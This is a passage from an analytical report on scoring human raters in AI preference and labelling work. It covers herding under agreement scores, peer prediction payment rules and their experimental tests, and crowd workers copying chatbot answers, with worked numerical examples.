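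Alimohammadi and colleagues found that established raters moved further towards the majority than newcomers did, and they interpreted this as a response by people who had lived through the change. The timing also fits that interpretation awkwardly, because established raters initially had less to lose. At first, only new contributors had to earn the right to write notes. Twitter extended the requirement to everybody later, according to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. The rise in prediction error is hard to interpret too. Herding could weaken the link between viewpoint and rating, but so could an influx of new contributors and topics.

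*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that once a note appeared publicly, raters whose past ratings resembled its author's became more favourable to it, and those with dissimilar records became less so. This suggests that seeing a consensus may provoke opposition as well as conformity. But ratings made after a note is published earn no credit, so they can't show how people behave when their ratings affect their scores.

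Alimohammadi and colleagues also model how conformity would affect the algorithm. In their model, each rater reports a weighted average of their own judgement and the consensus they expect. For example, if a rater would privately give a note 0.2, expects a consensus of 0.8 and puts 70 percent of the weight on their own view, they report 0.38. If raters behave like this, the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes stays wrong however many ratings arrive, and the algorithm places moderate members of the minority in the majority. The model assumes conformity, so it isn't evidence that conformity happened.

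Their proposed replacement gives more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the algorithm has allowed for their leniency and viewpoint, so a consistent dissenter keeps their influence. On later data, this reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent. But careless raters can be predictable too, for example if they support every note from their own side without reading it. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open how people would respond if the platform adopted the rule.

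### Where agreement scores work

The reward for herding depends on how evenly an item divides raters.

| How honest raters split | Agreement of a typical honest rater | Agreement of someone who always marks the majority answer | Agreement of a coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 91% | 95% | 50% |
| 80–20 | 68% | 80% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 52% | 60% | 50% |

On the clearest items, a 70 percent agreement cutoff quickly catches random answering and has almost no effect on honest raters. Agreement on these items also tracks accuracy. If a rater's peers are right 90 percent of the time and everyone errs independently, a 90 percent accurate rater will match a peer on 82 percent of items, a 70 percent accurate rater on 66 percent, and a guesser on 50 percent. In the experiment by Shaw and colleagues, penalising disagreement was one of the few schemes that improved accuracy.

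BGR quotes Twitter's statement that requiring new contributors to earn the right to write notes had raised average note quality so much that the company would apply the requirement to everyone. If Twitter measured quality by how often notes reached helpful status, though, the claim is partly circular, because the rule selects people who are good at predicting that status.

A platform should calculate agreement scores only on items expected to have a clear answer. It can identify these from the type of question, such as whether a stated date is correct, or from a pilot in which agreement has no consequences. It shouldn't judge clarity by how much scored raters agree, because herding can make a contested item look clear.

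### Telling conformity from honest convergence

Agreement can also rise for good reasons. Raters learn the guidelines, the company clarifies a vague instruction, or someone points out a mistake the others missed. The GlobalLogic meetings where raters settled their differences could have produced either kind of agreement.

Items on which the popular answer is known to be wrong show most clearly whether raters are learning to check answers or to predict one another. Suppose 70 percent of raters initially prefer a fluent answer that contains a false date. That share should fall if they learn to check dates and rise if they learn to predict one another. On ordinary items, where the popular answer is right, both changes increase agreement and accuracy, so a general rise in accuracy doesn't show which one occurred.

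Written reasons provide a second check. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (2026) compared votes in online communities with the comments attached to them, and found that peripheral members deferred to a visible consensus more than core members did. A rater who marks A but describes a serious error in A may be reporting something other than their own judgement. But short comments can mislead, because their wording often follows convention or, as on Fowler's first project, the managers' instructions.

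The topics on which answers change also help identify the cause. A clearer rule about medical advice should affect medical items, so if raters abandon minority answers on every topic at once, the new rule is unlikely to be the reason.

### When minority answers vanish

In reward-model training, the size of a majority affects how large a reward gap the model learns between two answers. Under the formula used at the start of RLHF training, an 80–20 split corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. If three quarters of the minority switch sides, the split becomes 95–5 and the gap rises to about 2.9. The model then learns too strong a preference, because one in five raters actually preferred the other answer.

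Hiring more raters would normally reveal such disagreement. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) used simulations based on real ratings of toxicity and safety to study how many raters each item needs. It concludes that the usual one to five are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Those calculations assume that raters report what they think. With ten honest raters, an item that splits opinion 80–20 has an 89 percent chance of drawing at least one dissent. If three quarters of the minority switch to the majority answer, the chance falls to 40 percent, at the same cost to the buyer.

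The missing answers may also come from the people best placed to judge. Munir and colleagues cite research showing that raters are significantly more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. If raters from the targeted group are a small part of the pool, both agreement scores and statistical models that assume one right answer count their extra flags as mistakes, so these raters can protect their scores by flagging less.

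## Paying for answers that predict other raters' answers

Agreement scores favour common answers because common answers are easy to match. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to correct for this. They still compare raters with one another instead of with an answer key, but they adjust the credit for a match according to how likely it was beforehand. Under the right conditions, honesty is then an equilibrium. But people in experiments have often not behaved as the theory predicts, and on two-way preference comparisons much of the reward for herding remains after the correction.

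### Treating an answer as a forecast

The name "peer prediction" comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005). The paper's example is about products, but its numbers also work for chatbot answers. In this example, half of the answers are sound and half are flawed. Raters approve 85 percent of the sound ones and 45 percent of the flawed ones, or 65 percent overall.

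A rater who finds a flaw still sees a 54 percent chance that another rater will approve the same answer. If the platform pays for agreement, this rater can expect to earn more by approving it too. Miller and colleagues' rule treats each report as a forecast of a second rater's report.

1. If the first rater reports a flaw, the platform forecasts a 54 percent chance that the second will approve. If the first rater approves, it forecasts 71 percent.
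2. The platform checks what the second rater said.
3. It pays the first rater the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to that outcome.

| First rater's report | Pay if the second rater approves | Pay if the second rater reports a flaw | Average for someone who found a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Approve | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Honest reporting now pays slightly more, because a false approval costs the rater a lot when the second rater also finds the flaw. Adding the same amount to every payment can make them all positive without changing which report pays best. Multiplying every payment by a large enough number can make reading the answer carefully worth the effort, and raters don't have to do any of these calculations themselves.

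Under a logarithmic score, forecasters expect to score highest when they state the probability they believe, and the proof that honesty is an equilibrium relies on this property. Only an honest report makes the platform's forecast match the rater's own belief about the second rater. The proof requires that the second rater is honest, that raters make mistakes independently, that they share the same beliefs about how often sound and flawed answers win approval, and that the platform knows those beliefs.

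Raters can exploit this rule by colluding. If everybody approves everything, each gets −0.34 every time, while honest raters average about −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the second rater at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and having raters fund one another's payments so that the group as a whole can't gain.

A single rater can beat the scheme too, by knowing more about other people than the platform does. Suppose the flaw is a wrong date that the rater expects 80 percent of others to miss. Reporting it then earns −0.65 on average, while approving earns −0.52. Miller and colleagues illustrate this problem with an economist on a review panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. They advise asking about each aspect separately, so that a rater's other knowledge doesn't help predict the next report.

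### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, spares the platform from having to know what raters believe, because it asks them. Each rater gives an answer and then predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be surprisingly common:

score for an answer = ln (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. If 30 percent of raters choose B when the average prediction was 20 percent, each of them earns ln(1.5), or 0.41. The other 70 percent chose A, for which the average prediction was 80 percent, so each of them earns ln(0.875), or −0.13. Raters who chose B earn more even though they are the minority. A second part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

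The truth serum relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who prefers B will usually give a higher estimate of B's popularity than someone who prefers A, and should therefore expect the group's average estimate to be too low. A rater who expects only 30 percent of others to notice a wrong date can still do best by reporting it, as long as they think the average prediction will be lower still. Because the predictions are about one particular item, the truth serum can reward a minority answer that Miller and colleagues' rule would penalize.

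Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 such rules and explains that this one requires raters to start from the same beliefs, choose from a fixed set of answers and be numerous enough for the shares to be smooth. A later version for questions with two possible answers works with three people. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, but some dishonest equilibria pay at least as well. Lehmann also notes that data from studies of this kind often contradict the assumption that raters start from the same beliefs.

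The extra question would add serious expense for a company buying preference comparisons. A rater who now makes one choice per item would also have to estimate a percentage, and the platform would need many raters on every item.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh (2013) removed the need for both the extra question and the platform's prior knowledge by using several items at once. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes describe the rule in a general form in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. The platform takes the rate at which two raters agree on items they both answered and subtracts the rate at which their answers would agree on different items, where a match can only be a coincidence.

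Suppose each item has two possible answers, each is right half the time, and raters are 80 percent accurate. Two honest raters then agree on the same item 68 percent of the time, just as they did when items split raters 80 to 20. They agree on different items half the time, so honest raters score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two raters who always mark A agree on every shared item and on every pair of different items, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

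| Rater | Compared with | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 80% accurate | Honest peers, 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Honest, 60% accurate | Honest peers, 80% accurate | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Always marks A | Honest peers, 80% accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always marks A | Peers who always mark A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Marks the opposite of what they think | Honest peers, 80% accurate | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

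Raters who take more care score higher. According to *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing using the Peer Truth Serum*, Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that high effort is, in some cases, part of the highest-paying equilibrium.

When there are two possible answers and raters' judgements are positively correlated, raters are paid more if everyone is honest than under any other combination of strategies, except everyone swapping the two labels. Swapping pays the same, but it is hard to imagine everyone doing it by accident. This guarantee is much stronger than the one Miller and colleagues proved.

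Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and others introduced in 2016, extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to tasks with more than two answers. It counts two answers as matching whenever one makes the other more likely than usual. On a five-point scale, "A is much better" and "A is slightly better" would probably count as a match. With two positively correlated answers, correlated agreement is the same as the original rule. With more answers, it guarantees only that honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking, and at least as much as other strategies. A rater who marks "slightly better" every time they think "much better" may lose nothing, so a buyer who uses the strength of preference has little protection.

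| Rule | What the platform must know | What the proof guarantees if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Raters' shared beliefs about the items and about one another | Honesty is an equilibrium, though others may pay more |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing, but raters must share beliefs and predict each other's answers | Honesty is an equilibrium, though others may pay as much |
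| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Nothing beyond the answers themselves | Honesty pays best, except for a tie with swapped labels |
| Correlated agreement | Which answers tend to go together | Honesty pays at least as much as anything else, and more than not looking |

### What the correction misses

The subtraction removes the advantage of an answer that is common across all items, but not the advantage of one that is popular on a particular item. The first kind arises when raters mark 90 percent of all comments as harmless and a rater sees a subtle insult that 40 percent of peers would flag. The second arises when a rater knows that answer A contains a wrong date but expects 70 percent of peers to choose it anyway.

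| Item | Possible report | Chance that a peer gives it on this item | Share of peers' reports across all items | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment with a subtle insult | Harmless | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| | Insulting | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| Comparison in which A has a wrong date | A is better | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| | B is better | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

On the comment, a plain agreement score would push the rater towards "harmless", while correlated agreement rewards an honest answer. On the comparison, the rater still gains by choosing A. When a platform shuffles the order of the two answers, A and B each win about half the time, so the amount subtracted is about 0.50 for everybody. Correlated agreement then ranks individual raters much as plain agreement does. Its main benefit on such tasks is that it stops a whole group from gaining by always marking the same side.

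This is consistent with the proofs, which assume that each rater learns only their own judgement of an item. A rater who can also tell what others will think doesn't meet that assumption.

Raters can also exploit this gap with shortcuts. If every rater picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is A half the time, they agree on every shared item and on half of the different ones. They score 0.50, nearly three times what honest raters get. A platform that anticipates this shortcut can block it by recording choices as "longer" and "shorter" before computing the score, because always choosing the longer answer then counts as a constant answer and earns zero. Copying the same chatbot is another such shortcut, which a later version of the rule accounts for.

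### Trick or treat

The best-known experimental test, *Trick or Treat* by Gao, Mao and colleagues, found that people paid by peer prediction were less honest than people paid a flat rate. It used a payment rule by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that includes Miller and colleagues' rule as a special case. The 1,988 players, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, read a story about children collecting sweets from a house at Halloween. The house is one of two types, which give out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each child secretly receives one sweet, then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child according to what all of them claim.

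Players worked through an 11-page tutorial and had to pass a quiz. Most then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same two or three strangers. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Everyone earned $1 plus a bonus of 10 cents to $1.50, equal to their average reward per round.

The four versions of the rule differed in how well they paid players who all made the same claim.

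| Version | Pay when everyone claims the same sweet | Expected pay if everyone is honest | Games in the commonest uninformative equilibrium at the end | Games in the honest equilibrium at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three players) | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | 46% (all M&M's) | 5% or fewer |
| 2 (three players) | $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
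| 3 (four players) | $0.80 for either, with more for breaking ranks | $0.90 | About 11% (everyone claiming at random) | None |
| 4 (four players) | $0.15 for either | $0.50 | Under 2% (all M&M's) | None |

In version 1, the share of games in which everybody claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third started doing so partway through. Players averaged $1.13 a round, compared with the 91 cents they would have earned by being honest.

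Version 2 made the two constant claims equally profitable to try to make it harder for players to settle on one. Many still settled on gummy bears, which made up 55 percent of the sweets. Some said afterwards that they had noticed this and coordinated on purpose.

Versions 3 and 4 removed the reward for unanimity, and players largely stopped making unanimous claims, but most didn't become honest. In version 3, more than half used a strategy close to random. Only 20 percent were honest for the whole game in version 3, and 16 percent in version 4.

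In a fifth treatment, people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, though they had no financial reason to. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest thing to do, and that people look for a better strategy when they are shown a table of payments.

Several features of the game made dishonesty more likely than it would be in paid rating work. The players could see their sweet, so answering honestly took no more or less effort than lying, and a rule meant to make people read carefully had nothing to improve. The instructions said that any claim was acceptable, whereas raters generally expect trouble for false answers. Players also stayed with the same partners and watched what they did, which is ideal for learning to coordinate. The flat-pay group had neither a payment table nor partners to watch, so it differed from the other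 groups in two ways.

Correlated agreement is also a newer rule than the one in the game, and it pays nothing for constant answers. That would remove the reason for what happened in versions 1 and 2. But version 4 also paid very little for constant claims, and none of its games ended with everyone honest. Making coordination unprofitable may therefore matter less than giving raters a rule simple enough that they aren't tempted to experiment with it.

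### Counting cameras in a crowd

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reports a more favourable result from a real task. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. Some workers read that images like this contained 60 devices on average, and this false hint raised their counts. Others read a correct hint of 34 or no hint.

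Faltings and colleagues tested which bonus would undo the damage. Their own proposal, the peer truth serum, pays workers for matching another worker's answer and pays more when that answer is unexpected. In theory the bonus is inversely proportional to how common the answer is. For the experiment they simplified it to 1 cent for a match close to the current average and 6 cents for any other match. They measured how far each group's average count was from 34.

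| Payment | Error with no hint | Error with a hint of 60 | Error with a hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the false hint, the peer truth serum cut the error from 5.63 to 0.80. Even if workers read the bonus as an instruction to avoid 60, that alone wouldn't bring the average so close to the right number. The bonus also did no visible harm when the hint was correct, even though it then paid more for matching another worker on a wrong count.

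The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Faltings and colleagues paid a flat 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the false hint was only 2.84, compared with 5.63. The lower pay is unlikely to have halved the error, so the higher figure may be partly due to chance. The advantage over the plain matching bonus fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also posted each version in separate batches instead of assigning workers at random. Because they scored the group's average, large mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out.

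The Bayesian truth serum produced the largest error with no hint and with the false hint. With the correct hint, only the bonus for a "reasonable count" produced a larger error. Under the truth serum, 28.5 percent of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9 percent under the other payments, and 78 percent found the instructions clear, compared with 95 percent. The bonus text, borrowed from Shaw and colleagues' experiment, evidently confused these workers.

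This experiment is weak evidence that workers don't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers, though Shnayder and colleagues cite it for that claim. Faltings and colleagues did not test for coordination. They used one photograph and discarded data from anyone who had already counted it, so workers had no chance to learn what others were doing. Shnayder and colleagues also point out that a count could be almost any number, which makes it hard for strangers to settle on one. Raters choosing between A and B would not have this difficulty.

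### Simulated raters who learn

No experiment has followed raters for months under correlated agreement. Shnayder and colleagues instead simulated how raters' strategies might change as they learn. The simulated population started with a mixture of strategies, and those that paid above the average gained followers, a process known as replicator dynamics. A payment rule is robust if many different starting mixtures end with everyone answering honestly.

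When payment depended on plain agreement, everybody could end up giving the same answer even if at least half of the population started out honest. Under the Jurca–Faltings rule, the population still came very close to giving a single answer, although in theory the rule has no equilibrium in which everyone does so. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, when there were two possible answers, the population became honest from any starting mixture of honest and constant reporting.

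To study more realistic settings, the researchers fitted models to 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given one another on 104 questions. Correlated agreement was among the most robust rules. A competing rule did equally well in theory, but only with a very large number of graders per piece of work, and it became much less reliable with three.

The simulated graders could grade honestly, always give the same answer, raise or lower every grade, or merge neighbouring grades. They couldn't choose the longer essay or guess what the majority would think of a particular essay. The simulation therefore supports using correlated agreement against the kinds of cheating it was designed to stop, but doesn't test it against the kinds it misses.

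Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated the rules on three million grades from edX, a provider of online courses. Correlated agreement gave steadier rewards than the other rules. But under every rule, graders gained relatively little by making an effort, because their peers often disagreed. Disagreement has the same effect in the example above, where an honest rater's score falls from 0.18 to 0.02 if raters split 60 to 40 on each item instead of 80 to 20.

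### Does the rule work, or the promise?

The truth serum has a longer record of tests with people, and most of them look favourable, but Lehmann points out that almost none of them tested the scoring rule itself. Because the rule is hard to explain, researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that it would work equally well without a scoring rule.

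Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, ran the test with the large samples the mathematics requires. People flipped coins and rolled dice in private and reported the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. They exaggerated less when told that honesty would earn more. Showing them their truth-serum scores as they went along added little, though it should have mattered more if the rule itself had been changing behaviour.

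Lehmann's review describes several other experiments of this kind. In one by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate an average of 77 percent of their earnings. The average was 47 percent when they were told that honest answers paid best, close to the 44 percent that others gave when the money was real. In another experiment, 81 percent of students said they would vote for a donation in a hypothetical ballot, compared with 40 percent in a real one. Telling students that honest answers paid best lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent. A third study found that this promise had no effect on how people described their health and well-being.

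The clearest evidence for the scoring rule itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec told participants nothing about honesty. Participants ticked the names they recognised on a list that included invented ones, and saw their score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, possibly because they were learning what the score rewarded, although Lehmann considers this weak evidence.

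Lehmann also mentions two trials of a later peer truth serum, one with students grading each other and one with online workers reporting data about themselves. In both, the researchers explained the basic features of the rule, and data quality improved slightly but significantly. Overall, Lehmann thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify using any of these rules in science, policy or business.

A platform could tell raters that honesty pays best without explaining the mathematics, but under peer prediction this is true only if the other raters are honest and the remaining assumptions hold. Danz and colleagues' students were also more truthful when they had only an assurance that accuracy paid, but their assurance was true whatever anybody else did. Lehmann cites a study in which honest answers did not earn the most, and warns that people may learn to distrust such claims. Paid raters would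 probably learn faster than survey respondents, because they compare notes and see their earnings every week.

### Why the results differ

People coordinated their answers when they were able to and had a reason to. Players in Gao and colleagues' Halloween game had fixed partners, a record of past claims, only two options and, in the versions where coordination was common, a rule that paid for unanimity. Workers in Faltings and colleagues' camera task had none of the first three. Players also gained nothing from extra effort in the Halloween game, whereas a rule could help in the camera task by making people count properly. The truth-serum surveys mostly measured how people respond to a promise, so their success doesn't conflict with the failure of a fully explained rule in the Halloween game.

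Paid preference work falls in between. It takes effort, which favours a scoring rule, and most raters don't choose their peers. But the answers are usually A or B, raters do the job for months, and many share a Slack channel with the people they are scored against.

### What a rating programme would need

The platform first needs to assign some items to at least two raters, because the rules can score only those items. Raters should not know which items these are or whom the platform will compare them with, and the platform should change the pairings often. It should also hide other raters' answers, because players in the Halloween game learned what to copy from the summary of past claims.

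Each rater must also answer enough shared items for the score to reflect more than luck. Suppose a platform wants to separate raters who are 80 percent accurate (expected score 0.18) from those who are 60 percent accurate (expected score 0.06). It accepts a 5 percent risk of failing the better rater and a 10 percent risk of passing the weaker one. If it compares each rater with one peer per item and knows the chance rate well, it needs roughly 140 shared items per rater. If one item in ten is shared, a rater would have to answer about 1,400 items before the platform could act on the score. With gold questions, the platform would need about 40 per rater, because a peer's mistakes wouldn't affect the score.

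With only 20 shared items, the weaker rater would score at least as high as the better one about a quarter of the time, which is too often for a score that decides who loses work.

Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that researchers have concentrated on whether these rules resist strategic reporting and should also ask how fairly the scores reward people after the fact. A platform that routes work by score needs both resistance to strategic reporting and fair scores. Miller and colleagues had earlier noted that steadier payments matter when scores decide whom to invite back. They found that payments under the logarithmic rule varied about a fifth less than under two standard alternatives when all three induced the same effort and the raters' errors followed a bell curve. However, the logarithmic rule can impose an enormous penalty on a rater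 after a single report that the forecast rated as nearly impossible.

The platform should calculate chance agreement separately for each kind of task. Suppose a project mixes jokes and threats, and raters mark 90 percent of the jokes as harmless and 90 percent of the threats as harmful. A rater who marks every joke harmless and every threat harmful, without reading them, agrees with honest peers 90 percent of the time on shared items and 50 percent across the whole project, for a score of 0.40. Honest raters get only 0.32. If the platform compares jokes only with jokes and threats only with threats, the rater who didn't read scores zero.

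Finally, comparing raters with people the platform already trusts would satisfy the central assumption that the peer is honest. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which 1,284 people on Prolific made forecasts. Some had to predict the forecasts of a group with an excellent track record. They were about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and more accurate than people who weren't scored. Trusted raters cost more, but they would need to answer only the shared items.

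## Raters who copy a model's answers

Asking a chatbot which of two answers is better takes a few seconds, and two raters who ask the same chatbot will usually get the same label. Copying therefore saves raters time and helps protect their agreement scores. Researchers have mostly measured copying in writing tasks, where it leaves traces. They have also proposed scores and payment rules meant to make copying unprofitable on tasks where the rater only clicks.

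### How common copying is

About six months after the release of ChatGPT, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often crowd workers copy a model's answers. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. To detect copying, they trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study. It distinguished the two with 99 percent accuracy. Of the 46 new summaries, it attributed 21 (46 percent) to a model. Counting only those it rated at least 98 percent likely to come from a model reduced the number to 15 (33 percent).

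There were so few summaries that even the lower figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 20 to 45 percent. Veselovsky and colleagues also chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a model, which made using a model unusually tempting.

More recent measurements mostly cover surveys, and their results vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with some questions that needed written answers. Under 10 percent of participants on Prolific appeared to have used a model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, which has since closed. Every participant had an approval rate above 98 percent, so a near-perfect reliability score did not protect against copying on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin inferred model use from pasting and similar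 signs, and could not confirm it.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific. It analysed the keystrokes of 928 people in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9 percent submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures meant to deter this. Their questionnaire answers were less consistent, but they outperformed the others by as much as 1.5 standard deviations, so a platform that scored participants on performance would have rewarded them.

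Surveys that ask people directly give higher figures because they count anyone who has ever used a model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34 percent of about 800 Prolific users had used one to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers promised participants that admitting it wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies.

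Estimates of model use depend heavily on how it is measured. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) found signs of model use in up to 45 percent of submissions, but its classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports gave different estimates. Xu and Malkin treat the 45 percent as an upper bound, since people also paste text that no model wrote.

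A much lower figure comes from Prolific, but the study behind it looked for software that fills in surveys, rather than people who paste in a chatbot's answer. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarises the study, in which the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 survey responses as probably not human. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* adds that the participants had high approval ratings and that two of the study's authors work for Prolific.

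These studies show that many paid participants copy when a task involves writing. They don't show that scoring makes people copy, because none varied whether people knew that a score would affect their future work. None measured copying on preference comparisons either.

### What reduces it

Asking workers not to use a model reduces its use somewhat, and combining the request with a practical obstacle reduces it more. In a follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a model for the same kind of summary (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then randomly assigned 720 other workers to nine versions of the task.

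| Estimated share using a model | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request for the worker's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut the estimate from about 28 percent to 16 percent. Each version had only about 80 workers, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Averaged over all versions, asking workers to use their own words had no significant effect.

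Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 people on Prolific whom they had asked to avoid it. Fewer than one in ten had used a model without the request, so the drop was a handful of people at most, and luck could account for part of it. The requests in both studies came with no threat, but the dismissals Cox reported show that a threat doesn't stop everyone either.

Veselovsky and colleagues also asked workers whether they knew of studies that track ChatGPT use on crowd platforms. Those who knew were no less likely to use a model. General awareness of monitoring therefore seems to do little to deter model use, though workers might react differently to a warning about their own scores.

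Asking raters afterwards whether they copied will miss most of those who did. Veselovsky and colleagues had their strongest evidence of copying against 31 workers, and only 11 of them admitted it.

Prevention also hinders honest raters. In summaries the classifier labeled as human-written, directly asking workers not to use a model lowered the share of essential keywords by 6.2 percent. Xu and Malkin found that disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. In preference comparisons, a careful rater may need to copy a sentence into a search engine to check a date, so disabling copying would slow down the people a platform most wants to keep. A clear written request is very easy to add and is the sensible first step.

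### Why scores reward copying

Copying can raise every kind of reliability score discussed so far. Suppose a chatbot picks the right answer 90 percent of the time, and raters must answer at least 16 of 20 gold questions correctly to pass a test. A rater who copies the chatbot passes about 96 percent of the time, while a rater who works alone with 75 percent accuracy passes 41 percent of the time. In the earlier example, raising accuracy from 75 to 90 percent took three extra minutes per item, but copying achieves the same improvement with almost no extra time.

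Agreement scores reward a rater for copying a model even when no other rater does, provided the model is more accurate than the average rater. Correlated agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, doesn't remove this advantage. The table assumes that A and B are each the correct answer half the time, and that honest raters are 80 percent accurate and make their mistakes independently of the model.

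| Rater | Compared with | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest rater | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Copies a model that is 80% accurate | Honest rater | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Copies a model that is 90% accurate | Honest rater | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Copies any model | Rater who copies the same output | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two raters who copy the same model score 0.50, however bad the model is, as long as it picks A and B equally often. Two raters who always pick the longer answer get the same score.

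In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that, in real data, GPT-4's answers correlated more strongly with human labels than two experts' labels did with each other. Under correlated agreement, a rater who copied GPT-4 could have outscored an expert.

### Discounting agreement that a model explains

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give raters credit only for agreement that a model's answers can't account for. The requester gets answers from its own model and compares raters only across items on which that model gave the same answer. The method works as follows:

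1. The requester runs a model on all the items, or on a sample of them, and sorts them into groups by the model's answer.
2. For each item that a rater answered, the requester picks a random peer who answered it too. The rater gains a point if their answers agree.
3. The requester picks another item from the same group that the peer also answered. The rater loses a point if their answer to the first item agrees with the peer's answer to this other one.
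4. The requester averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to how often the model gave each answer.

As with correlated agreement, different answers on a longer scale can count as agreeing, but the requester works out separately for each group which answers do.

Suppose the requester's model is 80 percent accurate, and take the items on which it chose A. On these, A is right 80 percent of the time, so an honest rater who is 80 percent accurate marks A on 68 percent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two honest raters still agree on the same item 68 percent of the time. On different items from the group, they agree 0.68² + 0.32² = 56.5 percent of the time, so an honest rater scores

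0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115

A rater who copied exactly the same output marks A on every item in the group. Two such copiers always agree, whether their answers are for the same item or different items, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. A copier and an honest rater agree 68 percent of the time in both cases, so the copier again scores zero. In this example, the score for copying falls from nearly three times the score for honest work to zero.

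The score for honest raters has fallen too, from 0.18 to 0.115, because some of their agreement with each other is also agreement with the model. Their score falls further as the model improves.

| Accuracy of the requester's model | Honest rater's score | Exact copier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.115 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.065 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.034 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 0 |

If a model is right 99 percent of the time, a platform would need a vast number of shared items to tell an honest rater from one who copies the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for subjective questions and for work where human experts set the standard. They warn that if models greatly outperform people, the method may reward the wrong kind of agreement. When two people agree with each other against a model that is almost never wrong, they have probably made the same mistake.

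### Which assumptions held

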